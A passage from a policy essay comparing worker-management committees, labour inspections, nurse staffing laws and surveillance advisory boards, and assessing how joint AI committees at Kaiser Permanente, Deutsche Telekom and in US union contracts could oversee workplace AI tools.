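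Five years later, according to Egarian, the state had spent under $300,000, which was less than a third of the money and less than $1,500 for each local committee. Local managers could settle cheap problems, but they passed most of the serious ones to the state's Office of Employee Relations, where committee members had little say. Angela DeVito, an industrial hygienist who had worked for the union, said the office "doesn't like to spend money". The union was still filing about seven complaints a month with the state's safety regulator over problems the committees hadn't fixed. Meanwhile, the rate of illness and injury rose to 15.3%.

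The injury rate is the weakest part of this evidence. Egarian doesn't give the starting rate, and teaching 500 members to recognise hazards might well increase injury reporting. She was also a union representative, though for a different union, and the state's account is missing. The unspent money is more convincing because better reporting can't explain it. Both sides had agreed to the budget, but the state could still reject each proposal to spend it.

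An AI committee can be limited by how much authority its managers have. If a benefits agency's managers must ask head office before changing the AI tool's contract, the committee will solve the problems that cost nothing and forward the rest to head office. The members should find out early how much the managers on the committee can spend without permission.

Egarian contrasts New York with a joint committee for state workers in Massachusetts. The committee found that mechanics were breathing asbestos and toluene, a solvent, while working on brakes and clutches. It organised training and wrote new procedures, but management said there was no money for equipment. The mechanics had to refuse to work on brakes before management would pay. Four months after the refusal, management installed asbestos enclosures in every garage for more than $15,000, and bought hundreds of respirators. Philadelphia's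 transit union had a less disruptive method. When management wouldn't act on a committee's recommendation, the union filed a grievance under its contract and asked for fast arbitration.

### Committees that met during the pandemic

Hall and Tucker (2022), in *Worker Participation in a Time of COVID*, studied Ontario's schools, hospitals and long-term care homes during the first year of COVID-19. They expected these workers to be in a relatively strong position, since most had unions and public employers. Many of the care homes had no functioning committee. Most school boards and hospitals had committees that complied with the law, but employers often wrote their safety plans without the committees and then showed them the finished version. When worker members commented on masks or ventilation, managers would reply that the plan already followed public health guidance.

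Inspectors can make a committee meet without ensuring that management acts on its concerns. At one hospital, the worker members pointed out several major gaps in management's plan, and management stopped holding committee meetings. The workers complained to the labour ministry, and an inspector persuaded the hospital to resume them. The problems with protective equipment continued, and were addressed only after a second visit and orders about the equipment itself. Across the province, about 1,500 of the 33,460 orders that inspectors issued over COVID-19 between March and December 2020 concerned consultation or other committee rules. Hall and Tucker argue that inspectors made sure meetings and inspections took place but didn't assess whether anyone could influence the plan.

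An inspector can easily check whether a committee met, but has to judge whether it influenced the employer's plan. A fairly simple rule could make that judgement easier by requiring the employer to show the committee a draft, record each change it proposes, and explain every refusal. The inspector could then see whether the plan changed between the draft and the final version. A manager could get around the rule by planting a few mistakes in the draft for the committee to correct, but that would take more work than ignoring the committee.

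Hall and Tucker interviewed 25 union officials and worker representatives and no managers, so employers might describe the same meetings differently. Along with complaints, they heard about a hospital that acted on its committee's suggestions. "They just did it," the worker co-chair said. The co-chair had begun asking about pandemic plans in December 2019 and wanted to check the stockpile of protective equipment, some of which turned out to be out of date. The hospital was glad of the help because the worker members remembered the SARS outbreak of 2003 and few of its managers did.

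Where employers resisted, the nurses' union bypassed the committees. In April 2020 it won a court injunction requiring four care homes to follow the official directives on protective equipment, and in May an arbitrator ruled against a larger group of homes. Some homes still didn't comply, and the union had to go back to the arbitrator twice. A binding decision is much better than a recommendation, but someone still has to check that the employer complies.

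### What inspectors add

The evidence is better for inspections than for committees. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found that inspected workplaces had 25% fewer injuries than workplaces without an inspection (relative risk 0.75). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.97, so the average reduction could plausibly be anything from 3% to 43%.

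The studies' results differ far more than chance would explain. I², a standard measure of this variation, was 99.28% out of a possible 100%. Some studies covered coal mines in the 1970s, others covered lorry companies or whole economies, and some counted only inspections that ended in a penalty. An average across such different studies is a poor guide to the effect of one more visit to a particular plant.

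The effect may also be smaller than 25%. For the studies published since 2017, the relative risk was 0.89, or 11% fewer injuries, with a much narrower interval of 0.83 to 0.96. That figure comes from only two studies, one based on the number of inspections per employee in European countries. But an older study in the review, which used California's random selection of workplaces for inspection, found a 9.4% reduction. Random selection rules out inspectors having chosen workplaces that were about to improve, so I put more weight on a figure near 10% than on 25%.

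None of this evidence directly compares committees that have an inspector with committees that don't. It does suggest that employers leave in place hazards they could remove, and that they remove some of them when an outsider with legal powers visits. Schubert and colleagues also report that inspections work better when they lead to orders or high penalties. A committee's advice apparently often achieves less than an order, which suggests that lack of information isn't the only reason hazards remain. An AI committee with no inspector behind it should therefore expect to achieve less than safety committees, whose average effect is already small.

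Inspectors are only a partial answer because there are so few of them. In 2019 the Auditor General of Ontario's *Health and Safety in the Workplace* estimated that the labour ministry proactively inspected about 1% of the province's businesses a year and investigated incidents at another 1%. The ministry's system contained only 28% of the businesses it was supposed to regulate. At 1% a year, a business chosen at random would have about a 10% chance of a proactive inspection in a decade. A plant with 60 workers would probably have a higher chance, since many businesses are tiny. In Germany, company visits by state inspectorates fell from about 624,000 in 1991 to about 134,000 in 2023.

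The auditor also found that, in a sample of 470 orders, inspectors had confirmed that the employer fixed the problem in 92% of cases. But among construction companies that inspectors had visited at least three times in six years, 65% had received repeated orders about protection from falls. So employers usually obey an order but often let the hazard return. A committee that inspects every month should notice returning hazards that an inspector who comes every few years will miss. Despite these weaknesses, Ontario had the lowest lost-time injury rate of any province from 2009 to 2017, although provinces may differ in how many injuries workers report.

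The same division of work would suit the benefits agency. A regulator could order the agency to lower the tool's error rate, and the committee could check each month that the rate stayed down.

### Nurses, with a committee or a number

American states have tried two ways of getting hospitals to employ enough nurses. Eight states require staffing committees, on which bedside nurses usually hold at least half the seats. California instead set a maximum number of patients per nurse, such as five on an ordinary medical or surgical ward. The staffing committees have expert members and a clear subject, so they are a favorable test of whether a committee can change what an employer spends.

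A study led by Xinxin Han compared these laws, along with laws that make hospitals publish their staffing levels. It used national hospital data from 2003 to 2018, according to the journal's publisher, Wolters Kluwer (2021). The table gives the main results, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported them.

| Type of law | Registered nurses | Nursing assistants | Licensed practical nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
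| Fixed ratios (California) | About 1 hour more per patient per day | About 0.25 hours more | No effect |
| Staffing committees | No effect | No effect | Small decrease |
| Public reporting | No effect | No effect | Small increase |

On a ward with 30 patients, one extra hour of nursing per patient per day adds up to 30 hours, or two and a half 12-hour shifts. On average, the committees did not increase registered nurses' hours.

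This comparison is closer to a fair test than most of the evidence on safety committees, because anyone can count nurses and reporting is not a problem. Its main weakness is that only California had comprehensive ratios at the time, so anything else that raised staffing there could have inflated the result. Some committees that worked may also not show up in the averages. Still, states often chose committees as a compromise when hospitals opposed ratios, and employers are unlikely to accept a compromise that costs them as much as the original proposal.

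Ratios don't always work either. Massachusetts limited nurses in intensive care to one or two patients each, and researchers who compared six of its teaching hospitals with 114 in other states found no change in staffing or patients' outcomes. In *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, an article for AFT, a union that represents nurses, the nursing researcher Linda Aiken, who supports ratios, responds that intensive care units in teaching hospitals already had similar staffing. If she is right, the limit had no effect because those hospitals already met it. A law that capped the benefits tool's error rate at 5% would likewise do nothing if the rate had just doubled to 2%.

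Oregon now combines the two methods. It has had legal ratios since 2024, and in June 2026 the limit on medical and surgical wards fell from five patients per nurse to four. Hospital committees can set stricter standards, and a hospital needs its committee's approval to use other clinical staff in place of the ratio. If the two sides of the committee can't agree, the legal ratio applies. This gives managers a reason to negotiate, which they lack when deadlock changes nothing.

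This seems to be the best model for an AI committee, provided somebody can choose the number. That is harder for AI than for nurses, because a regulator would have to decide which errors to count and, as Amsterdam found, which measure of fairness to use. The regulator could start with a simpler rule, such as requiring the agency to recheck 500 random decisions a month and return to manual screening if the error rate passes a limit. The committee could then agree to exceptions.

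### Boards that advise on police surveillance

In Oakland, Seattle and San Diego, the police generally need the city council's approval before they use a new surveillance technology, such as a network of licence plate readers. A board of residents reviews the plan first. The police have no seats on these boards, so the boards are not joint committees. But they do give advice on technology to people who can ignore it, and the council has to vote in public.

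Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after protests over a planned surveillance centre. Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department that wants surveillance technology must give the commission a report on its likely impact and a draft policy for its use. If the commission doesn't respond within 90 days, the department can go to the council without its advice, so the commission can't block a plan by doing nothing. The department gains nothing by stalling either, because it can't get the technology without a council vote. In Ontario, by contrast, equipment stays in use until the employer decides otherwise.

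The commission has influenced city policy. In 2019, Oakland banned its departments from using facial recognition, and soon afterwards it banned predictive policing, which uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Members of the commission had pushed for both bans. The commission had less influence when the police strongly wanted something. In late 2025 it declined to support a larger network of plate-reading cameras, but the council approved the contract that December.

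Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group writes an assessment of how each technology would affect civil liberties. In 2024 most of its members opposed a plan for street cameras and a centre where police could watch the footage live. The council approved the plan that October and extended the cameras to more areas the following year. The group kept its formal role but did not stop the plan from going ahead.

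San Diego's board had a harder time. The city created it in 2022, after residents learned that police were using streetlight cameras that the city had promoted as a way to study traffic. In 2023 the board voted against a police plan for about 500 new streetlight cameras with license plate readers, but the council approved it within months. Early in 2024 the council narrowed the ordinance so that fewer technologies needed review. City officials had complained that the original version covered too much routine equipment. The complaint was reasonable, because a volunteer board can't properly review hundreds of items. But the change also reduced the powers of a board that had just opposed the mayor and the police on a major project.

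Being overruled by councils does not make these boards symbolic. Voters elect councils to make such decisions, and many residents wanted the cameras. The requirement for a vote also forced the police to publish plans they might otherwise have kept quiet. The boards seem to be good at obtaining information and conditions, but poor at stopping a project that has strong political support. Amsterdam's Participation Council had much the same experience. A board may also start to withhold some recommendations if the body it advises can remove its powers by a simple vote, and no record would show which ones it withheld.

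### What 21 days cost

Ontario's deadline was a clear improvement on no deadline, and it is probably short enough for a recommendation about a conveyor guard. The danger is limited to the people who work near one machine, and the supervisor can tell them to be careful in the meantime.

The benefits agency's tool does harm much faster. An update that raises its error rate by 2 percentage points adds 100 wrong decisions a day. The rules allow the agency 21 days to reply, during which the update would add 2,100 wrong decisions. If the agency then rejects the recommendation, the errors continue.

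The reply is only one part of the delay. Ontario's committees must meet at least every three months, so if members wait for the next regular meeting, a fault that appears at a random time will go undiscussed for about 45 days on average. Suppose the managers then take 21 days to agree and another 30 to install a fix. The whole process takes 96 days:

- 4,500 extra wrong decisions before the meeting
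- 2,100 before the reply
- 3,000 before the fix

The total is 9,600, and the reply accounts for less than a quarter of them. Shortening the deadline to a week would prevent 1,400. Letting any two members call a meeting within three days would prevent about 4,200, so that change should come first.

The committee and the agency could set the deadline according to how quickly a fault causes harm. They would agree in advance on how many extra errors they could tolerate while waiting, then divide that by the number of extra errors expected each day. With a tolerance of 300, the fault above would need an answer in three days, which is enough time for caseworkers to recheck 100 decisions and find out whether the fault is likely to be real. If a fault raised the error rate to 10% only for self-employed applicants, who are 5% of the total, it would add 20 errors a day, and the agency would have 15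 days. Members might reasonably set a lower tolerance in that case, because all the errors would fall on the same small group.

The agreement also needs to cover what happens if the managers miss the deadline. Under Ontario's rule, the tool would keep running while a complaint was pending. The agency could instead agree that caseworkers will decide the affected applications by hand until the managers reply. Managers would then have a reason to answer quickly. Members would also have to be careful about what they flagged, since a false alarm would take up their colleagues' time.

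Delay is a problem even when nobody is stalling. A co-chair in Hall and Tucker's study described asking about infection rules that kept changing during the pandemic. By the time the employer answered, "they'd changed again". Software that the developer updates every week would cause the same problem, and even a careful reply about last month's version might be useless. The agency should have to state which version its answer applies to and whether the developer has changed the tool since.

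Finally, a recommendation about an AI system should cover past decisions as well as future ones. The agency can reverse a wrong rejection if it has kept its logs, whereas a new guard can't undo an injury. Over 21 days, the tool makes 105,000 decisions. If a fifth are rejections, rechecking all 21,000 at ten minutes each would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of one person's work. If the committee can show that the fault affects only self-employed applicants, and the tool rejects them at the same rate as everyone else, the agency would need to recheck only 1,050 rejections, which would take one person about five weeks.

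## Joint AI committees in workplaces

Ontario's 21-day deadline may be too slow for AI, but the best-documented workplace committee on AI has no deadline. It comes from an August 2025 agreement between Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached the agreement.

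Kaiser and its unions negotiated under unusually good conditions. They have had a formal partnership since 1997, and an older agreement protected employees against layoffs when technology changed, so they could discuss AI without first negotiating job security. The unions and management each had 17 representatives, who met six times between May and August 2025 for more than 150 hours in all. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before they argue over terms.

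Kochan presented ideas on worker involvement to both sides before the talks, and both could comment on a draft of the study. The researchers sat in on some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's, so their account probably explains the unions' reasoning better than it explains Kaiser's, although they are frank about what the agreement lacks.

### A task force and 3,500 teams

The agreement provides for a national task force of five labour and five management members. The task force deals with "national initiatives", meaning technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. A scheduling tool that Kaiser used in only one region would probably fall outside its scope unless both sides agreed to discuss it.

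Members of Kaiser's task force can share information about planned systems, invite outside experts, discuss problems and make recommendations, but they can't pause a system. Kaiser doesn't have to respond to a recommendation, give reasons for rejecting one, or wait for the task force's opinion before it buys something.

The agreement's one firm duty is that Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI technology it will use to monitor productivity or performance. Kaiser gives this notice "per local practice", and the union can pursue a dispute only under its local contract. The clause doesn't mention tools already in use or updates to them.

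The negotiators seem to have considered including hiring, performance evaluation and discipline in the commitment to ethical use. The text they approved, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), still contains a drafting note that moves these subjects from that commitment to the list of topics the task force may discuss. The change matters because these uses of AI can lead to an employee losing a job or missing a promotion.

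There are more than 3,500 unit-based teams below the task force. In each one, frontline workers and managers from one department, often with a doctor or dentist, already meet regularly to improve how they work. Under the agreement, the teams will get training in innovation and look for problems that AI might solve. Kaiser will also improve the database of the teams' projects, so that a clinic in Oregon can find out what one in Georgia has tried.

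This is a sensible way to use what frontline staff know, and Kaiser has some experience of it. When it introduced electronic medical records, union members trained as "peer advisors" became a trusted source of help for colleagues. But the teams' job is to suggest new uses for AI, not to check the systems already in place. The agreement gives a team a clear route for proposing a way to reduce paperwork, but it is much vaguer about what happens if a team thinks a tool is giving bad advice.

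It is also unclear who will read the teams' ideas. If every team sent in one idea a year, someone would have to sort about 67 a week. The negotiators considered giving this job to regional labour-management councils, but thought the councils were too busy and too different from one another. They left the question to the task force, whose ten members can hardly do it themselves.

### When involvement begins

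The hardest argument in the negotiations was about when to involve workers. Everyone agreed that it should be early, and the unions wanted this to mean from "inception".

If too many patients were missing appointments at a clinic, inception for the union negotiators would be when someone first asks why. A receptionist might know that many of these patients rely on a bus that often runs late, in which case the clinic may not need AI at all. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was the start of planning for implementation. By then the clinic would have bought software that predicts who will miss an appointment, and the receptionist could comment on the training and the screen layout.

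Managers had practical reasons for resisting an earlier start. Ideas and trials come from all over a very large organisation, and people at headquarters may not hear about them for months. One manager warned that a contractual promise to involve workers at inception would be hard to define and could lead to many grievances, which are formal union complaints that an employer has broken a contract. This seems right, because it is unclear whether an informal trial, such as three doctors trying out a chatbot over lunch, would count as inception.

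The final text does not use the word. It promises employee input during a technology's "lifecycle", which "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution. The task force is to be "a forum for early engagement". An arbitrator would struggle to enforce any of this, and Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's statement of values sets no "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

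A better solution would be to tie involvement to an event that leaves a record. Kaiser could promise to consult before it signs a contract with a supplier, or before a trial first affects a real patient or employee. Both dates are easy to check. They are slightly later than the unions wanted, but being able to enforce the right would matter more than having it earlier.

### What the unions asked for and didn't get

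Union negotiators repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI that Kaiser already used. Managers replied that this might not be feasible, because regions and departments buy many of their tools themselves. New York City's task force failed partly because it had no such list. A complete inventory might well take Kaiser years, but a rough one covering only tools that monitor staff or influence treatment would take much less time. Kaiser also needs an inventory itself, because it can't retest a tool after an update if nobody at headquarters knows the tool exists.

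The unions also suggested joining the committees that already make decisions about technology, which would have put workers closest to those decisions. Management objected that these committees discuss finances and confidential matters and need specialist knowledge. Both sides accepted that seats on the committees wouldn't be enough to ensure workers were involved early, and they compromised on a separate task force.

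A separate body works only if the decision-makers attend. Few of the managers in the negotiations chose Kaiser's technology, and some union members wondered who did. The study's summary says the task force will include people with direct authority over technology investments, but the agreement states only an "intent" to include executives with "experience in technology". Kochan and colleagues recommend appointing the executives who approve the spending. New York State's unspent safety budget suggests these are the most important appointments Kaiser will make.

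Nobody on the task force represents Kaiser's 12.9 million members, though a tool that sorts patients or drafts medical advice affects them more than anyone. Nurses and technicians can speak for patients on many subjects, but if a scheduling tool gave staff better hours and made patients wait longer, no one on the task force would represent the patients' interests.

### No results yet

A dispute over pay nearly ended the agreement. Alliance unions went on strike for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for about four weeks in early 2026. Kaiser ended the national negotiations and settled with each local union instead. The two sides kept the AI agreement and attached it to every local contract, which suggests that both valued it.

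On 16 April 2026, Holmes and Peasnall told Kaiser's staff in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that employees had approved 52 local contracts. The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, so by mid-August at the latest. In September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading its project database. The article also says the task force sets AI strategy for the whole organisation, although it can only make recommendations. By early December, neither side seemed to have published anything about the task force's meetings or recommendations.

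Meanwhile, other Kaiser employees were protesting about AI. KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI* describes a one-day strike that the National Union of Healthcare Workers and the California Nurses Association called for 18 March 2026 over AI in mental health care. Kaiser replied that the unions were misrepresenting its plans and that AI tools could give clinicians more time with patients. Neither union belongs to the Alliance, so the strike doesn't show that the Alliance's approach has failed. But the Alliance represents only about a quarter of Kaiser's workforce, and much of the same software will reach the rest.

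### Deutsche Telekom's joint groups

The German telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom has had joint rules on workplace AI for longer. Virginia Doellgast, a researcher at Cornell University, and Nell Geiser, research director of the Communications Workers of America, describe these rules in *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

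In the mid-2010s the company's works council organised an eight-month project on how algorithms and AI would affect employees. It used the findings to negotiate a series of works agreements, which are binding contracts between a works council and an employer. Under these agreements, management draws up a plan of the digital tools it intends to introduce and discusses the consequences with the works council. It must also consult the council before buying new technology. The two sides assess a tool's risk to workers, then jointly decide whether to prohibit it or negotiate over its use.

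The rule about purchases largely avoids Kaiser's argument over inception, because a purchase has a date. But an update can add AI features to software the company already owns, so an agreement written today should also cover major new functions.

Two joint groups of managers and worker representatives take over afterwards. An AI Ethics Committee checks whether AI systems comply with the ethical rules the two sides agreed on. A Workforce Analytics Expert Group reviews how the company uses data about its employees, holds regular evaluation workshops and provides training. Unlike Kaiser's task force, both groups have existing rules to check against. If a supervisor used call data to discipline someone, the expert group wouldn't need to debate whether that was fair, because the works agreements require the company to use such data for developing employees.

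Call-centre staff could choose whether to use an AI assistant that looked up information during customers' calls. Most used it, and they helped correct its mistakes. Under a 2024 agreement, employees choose their own shifts and an AI system combines their choices into a roster. Managers told the researchers that service quality had improved and fewer customers had to call back about the same problem.

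These results are encouraging, but they come from one company and have no comparison group. Managers who had spent years negotiating the rules may have been inclined to think well of them, and Geiser's union campaigns for similar rules in the United States. A better test would compare Deutsche Telekom's call centres with similar ones that introduced the same assistant without an agreement.

The joint groups also rely on the works council's legal right to withhold consent to technology that monitors employees. This gives the company good reason to settle problems in committee. If Kaiser copied the ethics committee without that right, the new committee would lack this leverage.

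The arrangement protects some workers better than others. A 2010 agreement at Deutsche Telekom requires the company to use automation to reduce subcontracting first. That gives its own employees some security and makes them more willing to cooperate, but the subcontractors' staff are the first to lose work and have no seat on either group.

### Contract clauses in the United States

American unions more often write rules about AI directly into their contracts. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract restricts AI-generated scripts, requires studios to disclose AI-generated material and lets writers decide whether to use AI software. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won a requirement that studios get members' consent and pay them when creating digital replicas of them. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside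 the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

Someone outside the company can enforce a contract clause, which gives it a large advantage over a committee like Kaiser's. The news organisation Politico introduced AI features that made mistakes, and its unionised reporters took management to arbitration. In late 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract's rules on notice and human oversight. The reporters only had to show the arbitrator that management had failed to do what it had promised, not persuade management that the features were bad.

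Enforcement took more than a year from the first disputed feature, though, and readers saw the errors in the meantime. A clause also covers only what its negotiators anticipated. The Writers Guild could write a good rule about scripts because everyone knows what a script is, but it is harder to write one for a hospital tool that doesn't exist yet. Regular discussion helps in such cases.

The Communications Workers of America has had technology committees since the 1950s, and many of its contracts provide for them. Nurses in National Nurses United use hospital technology committees to press the union's own principles on AI. A joint committee of Ford and the United Auto Workers will study AI for worker safety. Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas won back control over the order in which they clean rooms by analysing records from the software that had been giving them their instructions.

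### Do union members know about their clauses?

A right is unlikely to have much effect if nobody knows about it. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 American union members, conducted in January and February 2025 by the polling company YouGov. YouGov asked them whether their contracts regulated electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers, which is a narrower subject than AI in general.

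- 38% said their contract had at least one such provision
- 42% didn't know
- the remaining 20% or so said it had none

If everyone who gave an answer was right, between 38% and 80% of members had a provision, depending on the contracts of those who didn't know. The most common provision, reported by 23%, was a duty to notify workers before introducing a tool. Only 12% reported a right to correct the data a tool collected.

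The answers are probably not very accurate. Members whose contracts dated from 2021 or earlier were the most likely to report a provision, at 51%, compared with 36% for contracts from 2024 or 2025. The reverse would make more sense, because unions have paid far more attention to these tools recently. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that members know older contracts better, because different kinds of provision follow different patterns over time. Contracts usually last only a few years, so some members who gave older dates may have been thinking of a contract that had already been replaced.

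The share of respondents reporting a provision also varied widely by union. It was 54.5% for the Service Employees International Union and 17.4% for AFSCME, a large union of public employees, according to the survey's appendix (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026). With 194 and 125 respondents, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. In the main text, Hertel-Fernandez calls it "quite rare" for members to report three or more provisions, but the appendix shows that about 18% of all respondents did, nearly half of those who reported any.

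Members were divided on whether they had meaningful input into how their workplace used technology, with 38% agreeing and 34% disagreeing. The most common answer was "strongly disagree". Understanding a tool doesn't guarantee influence over it. Among members who strongly agreed that they understood how tracking tools affected their job, 28% didn't say they had input.

Members who reported a provision were more likely to say that they understood the tools and had input. The provisions may have helped, or engaged members may be more likely both to know their contract and to feel they have influence. In a 2024 survey by Hertel-Fernandez, unionised workers were 33% more likely than others to report regular automated monitoring. This raises the same doubt as reports of injuries, because their employers may have monitored them more or their unions may have told them about the monitoring.

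The survey did not cover whether employers obey these provisions, and no other study seems to have measured this across many workplaces. Cases like Politico's show that a union can enforce a clause, but not how many violations go unnoticed. A union could estimate this fairly cheaply by comparing the tools in use at 50 randomly chosen workplaces with the notices it had received.

Even on the most generous reading, few American workers have this kind of protection. Axios reports that nearly 90% have no union representation. If 38% of the rest know of a provision, they make up about 4% of the workforce.

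### How the arrangements compare

The table sets the main AI arrangements beside an Ontario safety committee.

| | Ontario safety committee | Kaiser task force | Deutsche Telekom | US contract clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | At least half workers | Five labour, five management | Works council, plus two joint groups | Union and employer; some add a committee |
| Information | Inspections, injury data, test results | Planned national systems; no inventory | Plan of digital tools; consultation before purchase | Usually notice of new tools |
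| Expertise | Trained members | Outside experts by invitation; no set budget | Own research, and by law an expert the employer pays for | Union's own staff |
| Power to stop | Two trained members acting together | None | Joint decision to prohibit a tool | Some outright bans |
| Duty to reply | 21 days, with reasons | None | Must reach agreement on monitoring tools | Depends on grievance procedure |
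| Outside enforcement | Government inspectors | Local grievance over notice of monitoring | Conciliation board and labour court | Arbitrator |

Kaiser's task force is weaker than an Ontario safety committee in almost every row of the table, and Ontario's committees are not generally considered powerful. It could still be useful, because it meets before Kaiser introduces a system, when the system is easier to change, and its members may be able to influence one another. But the rules wouldn't help the unions if Kaiser stopped listening. Kaiser could fix much of this, without giving the unions a veto, by agreeing to answer recommendations in writing by a deadline and to provide a rough inventory of its AI systems every year.

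### The employers' case

Kaiser's managers mentioned speed more often than anything else. They said that AI develops quickly, competitors are buying it, and slow decisions can deprive patients of something useful. Some managers also told the researchers privately that existing joint committees produced little of value, and they saw no reason to expect more from another one. That view isn't unreasonable, given the record of safety committees.

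The unions replied that involving workers early saves time, because frontline staff find flaws before they take long to fix. Both sides at Kaiser remembered tools that had caused trouble because nobody had asked the people who would use them. But early consultation can't save time on every tool. If, in a hypothetical case, it adds four weeks to each new system and a system that goes wrong needs 26 weeks of repairs, it saves time overall only if it prevents failures in more than about 15% of systems (4 divided by 26). If 30% of systems would otherwise go wrong, consultation has to prevent about half of those failures. If only 10% would, it can't save time even by preventing them all.

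So the managers are right about simple, reliable tools, and the unions about complicated ones that change how people work. Time isn't the only consideration, because a tool may run smoothly and still discipline nurses unfairly. The practical answer is to sort tools by risk, as Deutsche Telekom does, and to approve a spelling checker in a day but fully review a tool that scores employees.

Confidentiality is a narrower problem. A hospital negotiating with three suppliers doesn't want them to learn each other's offers, and it may have security reasons not to describe its systems widely. But a task force can discuss how a tool affects nurses without knowing its price. German works council members routinely receive confidential information, and the law forbids them to disclose trade secrets. Kaiser's managers already trust union leaders with sensitive matters on a joint task force about cutting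 costs. If that works, confidentiality doesn't seem a good reason to exclude union leaders from decisions about software.

Managers also doubted that busy union representatives could assess complex technology in time. This doubt is reasonable, since five people can't follow every purchase in an organisation of Kaiser's size. Giving representatives paid time and a permanent technical adviser would help more than adding seats.

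### A committee instead of bargaining

Unions have the opposite worry, that a committee will replace negotiation. In bargaining, a union can refuse to sign, and sometimes strike, but on a committee like Kaiser's it can only try to persuade. An employer that doesn't want to negotiate over a monitoring tool might send the subject to the task force, which could discuss it for a year while the tool is in use.

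American unions have historical reasons to be suspicious of joint committees. In the 1920s and 1930s many companies set up employee representation plans, often to keep independent unions out. Congress responded in 1935 by banning employers from dominating or supporting labour organisations. The ban is broad enough to cover some committees of employees and managers. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer without a union, which had created such committees to discuss matters such as absenteeism and pay. The company had decided what the committees would discuss and who could sit on them.

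Kaiser's agreement addresses this danger by providing that discussion on the task force "does not supplant" local notice and bargaining, so the unions keep every right they had before. But union leaders who have spent months building good relations with executives may hesitate to file a grievance against them. It might help to give the task force a time limit, such as 60 days, after which either side could take an unresolved subject to bargaining.

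However, Bell Canada's joint committees succeeded where ordinary bargaining had failed, and the survey offers tentative evidence that bargaining and participation can support each other. Unions that had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to have provisions on automated management, and so were unions that had invited members to bargaining sessions. These are only correlations, but they fit the German experience, where cooperation on committees depends on a right to say no. A committee seems most likely to replace bargaining where the union was already weak.

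### Proposals for workplaces without a union

Most proposals try to extend this kind of influence beyond the few workplaces that have it now. The most direct way is to have more unions. Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue for this in the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026. The paper is part of a series with a technology institute run by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Poydock and Sanders support the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form a union. Past versions would also have let arbitrators settle a new union's first contract if the employer wouldn't agree to one. An earlier Economic Policy Institute paper, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, suggests a smaller step, which is to clarify in law that workers may bargain about AI.

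This would add an outsider who can enforce promises, the most obvious thing missing from Kaiser's task force. But it would be slow. Congress has considered the PRO Act several times since 2019 without passing it, and even if it passed, workers would still have to organise one employer at a time.

Sectoral bargaining would cover more people at once. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* defines it as bargaining between one or more unions and multiple employers to set binding standards for a whole industry, sector or region. An industry standards board is a public body, usually with members from labour, employers and government, that proposes or sets minimum conditions across an industry without a union contract.

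Patrick Oakford argues for both in the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, also from November 2026. Federal labour law largely prevents states from making their own rules for private-sector bargaining. Oakford wants Congress to lift this restriction for bargaining over AI with several employers at once. But states and cities can already create standards boards if they design them carefully, according to Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2025).

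A board could hire experts once for a whole industry and set a standard, leaving each workplace to check that its employer met it. Oregon similarly combines legally required nurse-to-patient ratios with hospital committees.

The boards that exist are a mixed precedent. Nevada's board for home care workers and Seattle's for domestic workers can only recommend changes. Detroit's rules at least let workers start the process themselves, if 150 in an industry petition for a board. The Harvard centre warns that such boards can fail to give workers power. Speed is also a problem with AI. A board that takes a year to agree on a standard shouldn't try to regulate particular versions of software, but it could usefully require notice of updates, regular error checks and a way to appeal to a human.

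In 2024 the same centre proposed that workers elect AI impact monitors, alongside commissions for whole sectors. A monitor's role would be similar to a safety representative's, but for AI. The main advantage is that a workplace wouldn't need a union to have one. But a monitor without a union could lose shifts for speaking up, like any other non-union representative. Monitors would need at least the right to call in an inspector, as Swedish and Australian safety representatives can, and inspectors who understood the software.

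National councils can complement workplace committees but can't replace them, because they are further from the workplace. Canada's federal council on labour and AI could help shape laws and training programmes, and it might notice the same problem appearing in many industries. But it would struggle to find out that one hospital's tool had started giving nurses impossible schedules.

In April 2026, OpenAI called for workers to have a formal way to collaborate with management on AI. Support from a leading developer is significant, but collaboration can mean anything from Deutsche Telekom's joint decisions to a suggestion box. The difference depends on whether workers can get information, an answer and outside help when management disagrees. In American workplaces without a union, an employer that set up a joint committee on its own might also break the 1935 ban. A law could avoid this by letting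 workers choose their own representatives and the subjects they raise.

A forum of workers and their managers would also leave out OpenAI. If hospital staff found that a model gave worse advice about one group of patients, their managers could stop using it or complain to the supplier, but couldn't retrain it themselves.

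## Whether a committee can reach the company that builds the model

A committee at a hospital or benefits agency can change how its own organisation uses an AI tool, but the developer holds the training data and full test results, and controls the safeguards and update schedule. The developer has no seat on the committee and usually no duty to respond to it.

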